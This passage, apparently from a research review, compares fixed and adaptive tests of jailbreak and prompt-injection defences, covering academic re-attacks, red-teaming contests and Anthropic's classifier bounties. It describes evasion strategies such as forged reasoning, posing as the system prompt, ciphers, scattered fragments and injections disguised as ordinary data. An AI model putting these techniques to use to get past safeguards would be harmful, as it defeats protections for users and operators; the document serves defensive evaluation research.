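He and colleagues compared more defences, all against prompt injection, and the ranking changed considerably. The table gives average attack success rates on Qwen3-4B for four of their eight defences.

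| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.33% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign, a trained model | 3.52% | 12.5% |
| Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| RETA | 2.90% | 2.92% |

PIGuard did slightly better than MetaSecAlign against fixed attacks but gave no protection against adaptive ones. Across all eight defences, the rank correlation between the fixed-attack and adaptive-attack columns is 0.41 on Qwen3-4B and 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B. By comparison, Timm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between two sets of fixed jailbreaks.

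The levels in the two columns are not directly comparable. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. This affects the rankings less, because every defence faced the same cases within each column. RETA came first in both, but its adaptive result is based on seven successful attacks in 240 attempts on those 40 cases.

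## Published defences attacked again by adaptive attackers

Many other published defences share the weakness He and colleagues found in PIGuard, a filter that stopped nearly all fixed prompt injections in their comparison but gave no protection against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked PIGuard and eleven other published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

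Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used jailbreaks against only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. They attacked the other ten with prompt injections, so most of the study is indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

The defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text, sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to block known jailbreaks.
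- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that screen text for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key in the presence of the untrusted text and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that it takes both times.

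### The attackers and what they achieved

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first followed the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals, and they used it only against RPO. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning against one defence at a time. The researchers gave it the methods section of the defence's paper. For each test case it ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and it received the response and a score after each attempt. The third was a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score. The fourth was a crowd of human volunteers. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much effort it would take.

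On requests from HarmBench, the trained attacker had a success rate of 98% against the jailbreak defence RPO and 100% against another, Circuit Breakers. Among the prompt injection defences, StruQ failed in every case tested. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains injections, the search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%.

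Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against their own adaptive attacks, and it detected almost all of them. The trained attacker still got past it in every case. A developer's adaptive tests can therefore also be too weak. Earlier, in image recognition, researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already used adaptive tests.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the same search on AgentDojo against seven add-on defences, each paired with four models. Each cell of the table gives the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's own fixed injection worked, followed by the share in which the search found a working injection.

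| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
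| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The added defence often contributed little to a low attack success rate in the fixed test. Spotlighting let through 1% of attacks when paired with MetaSecAlign, but MetaSecAlign let through only 5% by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting let through 28%, hardly less than with no defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed injection in every scenario with or without a defence, so the fixed test could not distinguish between the seven defences on that model.

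PIGuard resisted the attacks best on three of the four models, but it reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The search succeeded without new families of attack. It used encodings, other languages, unusual formats and various disguises, and Nasr and colleagues noticed only strategies already in the literature or on the internet. It probably did better than the fixed test because it selected among known strategies and adjusted the wording to the defence. The fixed test used a single template, so a fixed test with wider coverage might have exposed some of the same weaknesses.

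Knowing how a defence works also helped the attacker. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and 95% with it.

The study has limits as a comparison of fixed and adaptive tests. The search had up to 800 tries at each scenario, so part of every gap in the table comes from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the headline rates, because they used different benchmarks and chose, for each of the twelve defences, the attack they thought most likely to work. They left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks.

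### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which were prompt injections on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The search had also attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This compares one run of the search with the best result from up to several hundred people, and Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs would have improved the search's results considerably. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. This limited evidence suggests that the search was about as good as a strong individual, and that the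 crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

The competition was less useful for measuring how much protection each defence gave, because the share of submissions that succeed in an open competition depends heavily on who takes part and how often they try. For five defences, the organisers ran the same task with and without the defence on six models. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or the same people had practised on one before trying the other, and not because the defences helped the attackers.

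### Whether the order of the defences survives

The fixed tests mismeasured how much protection the defences gave, but they may still have ranked the defences correctly. The headline rates for the twelve defences do not show whether the ranking was right. The results for the seven add-on defences allow a rough check, because each was attacked with the same kind of search on nearly the same scenarios.

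The rank correlation between the fixed results and the search results is 0.74 on Gemini, 0.34 on MetaSecAlign and 0.20 on Llama. It is undefined on GPT-5 Mini because every fixed result was zero. Much of the agreement on the three other models is due to PIGuard, which came first or joint first in the fixed test and first in the search on each of them. Without PIGuard, the correlation on Llama falls to -0.29. The fixed injection therefore helped identify the best of the seven defences but was a poor guide to the order of the rest. Seven defences are too few for precise correlations, and all of this evidence concerns prompt injection.

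#### Ten attempts instead of one

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a similar comparison for jailbreaks. In the fixed test, a model received each of 300 HarmBench prompts once. In the adaptive test, an attacker modelled on PAIR made up to ten attempts at each request and received the model's reply after each attempt.

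They tested three defences that don't change the model's weights. The first is Spotlighting, applied to the user's whole message. The second, the self-reminder, follows the message with a note about the model's safety obligations. The third, their own layered defence, combines the other two and then has the model check its answer in a fresh context before releasing it. The table gives the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once.

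| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen the ranking stayed the same, but most of the apparent protection disappeared. The layered defence let through 45.0% of adaptive attacks, a higher share than the undefended model let through in the fixed test.

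On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting scored almost the same in the fixed test, but Spotlighting was about twice as easy for adaptive attackers to defeat. Bayoumi and colleagues say the fixed test ranked the two defences in the wrong order. That slightly overstates the result, because the scores differed by one percentage point, which was well within chance. The fixed test failed to detect a large difference, rather than reversing it. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that Spotlighting did worse because it asks the model to treat a message as mere data, and an attacker with several attempts can argue a model out of that more easily than out of a plain safety obligation.

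Most of the increase seems to have come from repeated attempts. Across all eight combinations of model and defence, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt was within seven points of the fixed test's. Bayoumi and colleagues then repeated the attack on 100 requests with Qwen, hiding the replies so that the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed. It succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model and 41 against the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 for an attacker that could read the replies. These differences could be due to chance. A test with ten varied attempts per request might therefore have found most of the weakness without adapting to the defence. However, the attacker was a small model, and a more capable one might learn more from the replies.

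A developer could not have calculated the ten-attempt rates from the fixed test, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together and the attacker's prompts differed from the benchmark's. If each attempt on Llama had succeeded independently at the fixed-test rate, at least one of ten attempts would have worked on about 57% of requests with the self-reminder defence and 52% with Spotlighting. The measured rates were 16.3% and 31.3%.

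Saving the successful attacks for a later fixed test would not solve the problem, because they become an ordinary static test when used on a different system. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen and replayed each one once against Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% worked.

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered defence on both models, though on Llama its advantage over the self-reminder under adaptive attack could be due to chance. The layered defence also increased refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

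#### Clear leads and near ties

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one. BCT trains the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both. ACT trains it to have the same activations for both just before it starts to reason. Both methods used the same training data, about 100 harmful requests paired with PAIR-style jailbreaks.

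For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it 40 attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests for which jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | ACT, fixed | BCT, fixed | ACT, adaptive | BCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 18.4% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 33% | 57% |
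| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1% | 1% |

The fixed test produced a clear winner, ACT, only on the two Qwen models, and ACT also won there under adaptive attack. On Gemma and Phi-4, the differences in the fixed test were small enough to be chance, but the defences performed very differently under adaptive attack. On GPT-OSS-20B they tied. Together with the results from Bayoumi and colleagues, this suggests that a clear lead in a fixed jailbreak test usually holds under adaptive attack, but that a near tie is little reason to think two defences are equally good. The evidence covers five defences and seven models, and none of the models has more than about 20 billion parameters.

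Prompt injection provides a counterexample. Shah and colleagues also trained ACT and BCT against injections and tested both on AlpacaFarm, where the injection tries to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections succeeded 39.3% of the time against ACT and 27.6% against BCT, and two other fixed benchmarks also favoured BCT. The ranking reversed when an adaptive attacker had eight attempts at each task, succeeding on 37.0% of tasks against ACT and 57.4% against BCT. On Qwen3-8B, fixed AlpacaFarm injections succeeded only 0.7% of the time against ACT and 2.5% against BCT, but the adaptive rates were 59.3% and 94.4%.

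In the jailbreak tests, the attacking model started from PAIR-style examples, a family both defences had trained on, so ACT's low attack success rates may not extend to an attacker who starts with ciphers or long conversations. The adaptive attack was also sometimes weaker than the fixed jailbreaks. Against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 51.0% for the fixed jailbreaks. A real attacker could use both, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the danger.

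#### Defences that do not try to recognise the attack

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences against prompt injection. The attacker sees only how often an injection succeeds and has six rounds to improve it. The same injection has to work across different user requests. The table gives attack success rates for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, as a share of all pairings of a user task with an injected task.

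| Defence | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.83, much higher than in most earlier comparisons. The main exception is PIGuard, which fell from joint first to sixth. A developer who relied on the fixed test might have chosen PIGuard over CaMeL, since both scored zero and PIGuard let the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

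PIGuard removes sentences that look like instructions, and it failed because the attacker learned to write injections as ordinary data, such as an entry on a bill. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and block actions that depend on untrusted sources, rather than trying to recognise injections, so rewording the injection makes little difference. A good result against fixed attacks probably predicts more when the defence does not depend on what the attack looks like. With CaMeL, however, the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% undefended. Jailbreak defences have no close equivalent to CaMeL or ROPE, because the harm lies in the text the model writes rather than in an action that a separate program can block.

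Some adaptive rates in the table are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be newly written, even when an existing one worked better. These lower rates are not evidence that the defence had become stronger.

They also describe an earlier re-test from 2025. Zhan and colleagues used four variants of GCG against eight prompt injection defences and fairly consistently achieved high success rates. Those attacks needed access to the model's internals, and the defences were the simpler kinds that filter or rewrite prompts.

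Adaptive tests sometimes rank defences differently. He and colleagues found that MetaSecAlign resisted adaptive injections better than PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues found the reverse, with attack success rates of 96% against MetaSecAlign 70B and 61% against PIGuard on Llama 3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign 70B was made from. The studies used different models, tasks and numbers of attempts. A developer who replaces a fixed test with one adaptive test therefore still doesn't know whether its ranking would hold against another attacker.

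### A detector that learns only from safe examples

A detector can fail on new attacks because it has overfitted to old ones. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* by training a detector only on safe examples. They argue that such a detector can in principle flag attack strategies that nobody has labelled.

The detector passes the model's activations at the end of its answer through a sparse autoencoder. It then finds the nearest of 50 to 200 groups of safe examples and measures the answer's distance from that group's centre, using only the features most often active in safe text. It flags answers that are too far away.

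Chen and colleagues tested it on harmful requests, hateful text and attacks produced by eight methods from HarmBench. On the five larger models, the simpler of their two versions had an average AUC between 0.856 and 0.937. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 26% and 68% of the unsafe examples.

The detector had seen attacks like these in training, because its safe examples included conversations in which the models refused HarmBench attacks.

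Unfamiliar harmless text was a larger problem. When the researchers added two kinds of it to the test, the AUC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models, and on three it was worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.986. But this adjustment requires labelled attacks, which weakens the case that the detector can do without them.

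These results are static, because any HarmBench methods that optimised their prompts did so against the underlying model and not the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for prohibited answers whose activations stay close to a group of safe ones. There is reason for caution because each of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed often once the attacker could see its scores.

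### How strong an attacker to assume

Defenders of static tests can reply that most people who try to misuse a model do not train an attacking model or run 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The results from Bayoumi and colleagues partly support the defenders' reply. A fixed test gave a fair estimate of how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed, which is useful for predicting what happens when someone tries one prompt and gives up.

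Ma and colleagues make a related objection to unlimited attackers. They argue that Nasr and colleagues established whether defences can be broken in principle, while a test with a small budget is a better measure of practical risk. The two kinds of test can give very different results. PIGuard's failure rate was 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the *AutoDojo* tests. The models also differ, so the attackers' resources may not explain the whole gap.

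More resources do not always help an attacker much. Doubling the *AutoDojo* attacker's rounds from six to twelve raised its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving it PIGuard's scores and the reason each injection had failed lowered the rate to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

A defence that an attacker can eventually break may still slow the attacker down. In the scenarios where the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working injection with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The number of queries matters to an operator who can suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, but a success rate after 800 queries does not show it.

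But trying repeatedly takes little skill. The attacker that never saw a reply got past the layered defence on 41 of 100 requests within ten attempts, compared with 11 in the fixed test. Attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Static tests with one attempt per request can therefore underestimate the risk even from unsophisticated users who are willing to try again. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, the operator cannot limit their attempts, so the first-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how often they will eventually succeed.

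## Red-teaming competitions and bug bounties

A test built from a list can include only the attack families its makers thought of. In an open competition, participants choose the attacks, so families the organisers left out can still appear. A bug bounty works similarly, but a company pays people for each weakness they report and often limits entry to those it has invited.

### Contests on prompt injection, 2023 to 2025

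Most of the large contests concerned prompt injection, so they are indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which people tried to make a model abandon a task such as translation and output a set phrase or a hidden key. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) organised a capture-the-flag contest, described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, in which teams wrote defences for a secret string and then attacked one another's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, where participants made AI agents break their stated rules by chatting with them or by planting text in material the agents read. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) asked participants to write an email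 that would make an email assistant send an unauthorised message.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | $37,500 | 9 of 10 challenges solved |
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | 163 teams | 137,063 chats | Cash and travel grants | All 44 defences broken |
| LLMail-Inject, December 2024 to April 2025 | 839 | 461,640 | Cash | About 3,000 different emails evaded the defences and triggered the action |
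| Gray Swan agent contest, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | $171,800 | All 22 models broken |

HackAPrompt produced the clearest example of a new technique, an attack that was new to its organisers and that they called Context Overflow. It pads the prompt until the model has room for only a very short answer. The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their challenges were robust, but participants solved nine of the ten within a few days. The organisers then built a taxonomy from the submissions. Damianakis and Psounis count 29 techniques in it, some of which fall outside their own newer taxonomy, including an attack aimed at a second model that checks the first.

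In the capture-the-flag contest, the best attackers mostly adapted known tricks to particular defences. All three winning defences hid the secret among decoys. Attackers responded by extracting the decoys and telling the model to ignore them. Many participants had also correctly guessed that other teams' defences would resemble their own. Longer conversations helped too, since 15% of successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. But breaking a defence once is an easy standard to meet, and only 4% of all chats extracted a secret.

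The most common successful strategies in Gray Swan's contest were posing as the system prompt, forging the model's own reasoning, and pretending that a new session had begun. In one part of the contest, which was close to ordinary jailbreaking, participants tried to get prohibited content by chatting with the agent. They succeeded in 4.8% of those sessions, compared with 27.1% of sessions that used planted text for any purpose.

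Abdelnabi and colleagues designed their contest to push participants beyond known attacks. After a first phase with 370,724 submissions, they strengthened the defences and blocked the earlier attacks along with close paraphrases. Participants still found new emails that worked. But the block list compared wording, so an email could get through by using an old family of attack in new words. The organisers later had a language model sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families. Several of these, such as obfuscation, false authority and social pressure, were already well known.

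A language model wrote 500 new emails based on those families, and 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2, neither of which existed during the contest. MetaSecAlign let through fewer than 5% of attacks on older benchmarks but 32% of the original contest emails, even though those were written to attack other models. Some of that difference may arise because the organisers' test sets include emails chosen because they had already worked. Even so, it suggests that a static test can find more weaknesses if many different people write the attacks.

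None of these contests measured how many successful attacks an existing list would have missed. The organisers sorted the attacks after seeing them, as Giarrusso and colleagues did when they refined their taxonomy on the Rome challenge. A family in the final taxonomy may have been new, or may just not have had a name before. To find out, organisers would have to set a taxonomy before the contest and count the successes that fall outside it.

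### Contests in 2026

Gray Swan held another contest, on indirect prompt injection, in late 2025 and, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), had repeated it five times by August 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on the first round in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In that round, 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. There were 8,648 successful attempts, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

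The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was forged reasoning, which participants had also used in the 2025 contest, and the next two were forms of social engineering that researchers had described long before. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant submitted all 63 attacks in that group, so the contest might have missed its most widely applicable attack if that person hadn't entered.

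Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore have scored perfectly on a benchmark collected only from attacks on Qwen3 VL, even though participants successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. When developers compile a list of known attacks, the models those attacks were written for may matter as much as the number of attack families on the list.

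In Security Arena, held in March and April 2026, participants submitted programs instead of prompts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 21 attacking and 20 defending entries, all using the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The 21 scenarios covered prompt injection, data leaks and related threats. When the organisers ran their own basic attacker against their basic defender, the attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three others. The average attack success rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the organisers include.

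Later in 2026, Gray Swan also ran a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injections against agents already in commercial use.

### Jailbreaks in conversation

The clearest evidence about what a list can leave out comes from people paid to attempt jailbreaks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI, asked experienced people to attack four defences through conversation. All four had done well against automated attacks, and all protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. RR (the method behind Circuit Breakers) and Cygnet alter the activations that lead to harmful output. LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

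For each of 240 requests from HarmBench, one tester had 30 minutes to find a jailbreak. If an attempt succeeded only partly or a reviewer rejected it, up to two more testers could start from scratch. A person and then GPT-4o checked the successful answers. The table shows the share of requests for which a jailbreak worked. The middle column counts a request as jailbroken if any of six automated attacks succeeded.

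| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The automated tests badly underestimated the attacks' success rate against three of the defences. RR, LAT and DERTA ranked in the same order in the automated and human tests, with DERTA the weakest of all the defences in both. But RR and LAT differed by only four requests in the automated tests and by 57 in the human ones, so a near tie again hid a large difference. Cygnet seems to have fallen from first place to second, but that comparison is less reliable because its automated results came from its developers' paper, under different conditions.

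All six automated attacks used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one message. A developer could have added many more families of single-message attacks to the test without including a conversation. Li and colleagues collected 537 successful jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, from these tests and a smaller one on biological knowledge. Several of the testers' tactics worked against every defence, including disguising the request and approaching it through harmless-looking steps.

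The number of messages may not explain the whole gap. People also had more than one attempt, could adjust the randomness of the model's answers, and could draw on experience from earlier commercial testing. Li and colleagues did not limit the same people to one message, so their results don't separate the effect of conversation from that of human skill.

### Constitutional Classifiers from synthetic tests to open attack

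Anthropic tested one line of jailbreak defences in several ways over about a year, so successive results can be compared. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters for a model's inputs and outputs on synthetic examples. They generated the examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and prohibited content, and varied them by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak techniques. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

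Anthropic began with a private bounty on a prototype. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten prohibited questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

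That result is weak evidence about the robustness of a system people could use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The criterion was also strict, and Willison argued at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Nine reports did contain answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail level, though Sharma and colleagues attribute many of the best scores to weaknesses in the automated grader. Participants had found that long answers or harmless-sounding versions of a question could earn points without providing much dangerous information.

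The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on synthetic jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Thousands of the test prompts used techniques the researchers had left out when varying the training data, so this was partly a held-out test. The test may not have been fully independent, because they had set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

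A public demonstration in February 2025 contradicted that forecast within a week. According to Anthropic's web page on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Over the next two days, four participants obtained answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

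The demonstration is consistent with the 4.4% figure, which was an average over fixed prompts, whereas the participants could keep searching for the worst case. Familiar strategies were enough, as in the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. The main ones here were ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounty testing of that generation and of three successors. The table compares the results with the earlier ones. Here a universal jailbreak means one that got the model to answer every question in the test, apart from the borderline case.

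| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounty on the prototype | Over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 hours | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Later bounty, previous generation | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Later bounty, exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Later bounty, two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 0 |
| Later bounty, production version | 198,000 queries | 0 |

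Later tests of the previous generation revealed two main weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or make the model disguise its answer so that the output filter could not understand it without seeing the question. Neither weakness was wholly new, although Cunningham and colleagues call both novel. The MLCommons taxonomy has a category for assembling fragments, and participants in the public demonstration had already beaten the filters by replacing the names of chemicals. The demonstration was therefore a better predictor of one of the later problems than the synthetic test had been of the demonstration's results.

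The exchange classifier addressed both weaknesses by classifying each answer together with its question. The two later versions kept this design but sent only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more compute. The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to jailbreaks cannot come from blocking nearly everything, as the prototype's might have.

It did slightly worse than the zero in the table suggests. Participants found one jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. That jailbreak would count as universal under the broader definition, which requires success on most requests rather than all.

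### What participants try and why

People who enter contests are not a random sample of attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on their results. Anthropic chose participants for its private bounty from 800 applicants, partly for their experience and ethical judgment. Subject expertise can also matter. Li and colleagues asked testers without technical training in biosecurity to recover biological knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. The testers struggled to do it in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit.

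Prizes also affect which attacks people look for. HackAPrompt gave double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate prize for beating FlanT5-XXL. Only 10% of the prompts on its practice page went to the third model, GPT-3, which the organisers had expected to be the most popular. Longer prompts also lost points, which discouraged long attacks. In Anthropic's private bounty, an answer earned the full reward once it reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

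Contest goals can be easier or harder than real misuse. Making a model print a set phrase or reveal six characters is much easier than getting correct instructions for a long technical process. The public demonstration also had an automated grader, whereas someone planning a chemical weapons attack might have to test the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while a company watching real traffic could update them or investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

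### When nobody wins

A contest may have no winner because the task was impossible. HackAPrompt's tenth challenge allowed only emojis, and its organisers are not sure that a solution exists. In other cases, the search may have been too short. If people find universal jailbreaks independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, there is about a 5% chance of finding none in the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's private bounty. The bounty could therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only an average time to a universal jailbreak of less than about 1,000 hours.

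By the same formula, chance alone could explain the different results of the private bounty and the public demonstration. The demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the bounty's 3,000 hours would produce none 44% of the time. The prototype's very high refusal rate suggests that it may have been stronger than the system in the demonstration, but the lack of a winner is weak evidence for this. The calculation is rough because participants learn from their failures and differ in skill.

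The evidence for the production version is similarly limited. Cunningham and colleagues counted any jailbreak that drew answers to more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation and 1 in 198,000 against the production version. If the production version were no better, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The change in design makes improvement likely, but the count alone does not establish it. For the two-stage version, 569,000 queries inside the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

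## Tests of released models, attack family by attack family

Most of the defences in the previous sections were research prototypes or protected small models. A few outside groups have attacked released models, including the strongest commercial ones, with several families of jailbreak. Their results show whether a model that resists one family also resists others.

### Four attack families against three Claude models

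Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten hazard categories and four attack families:

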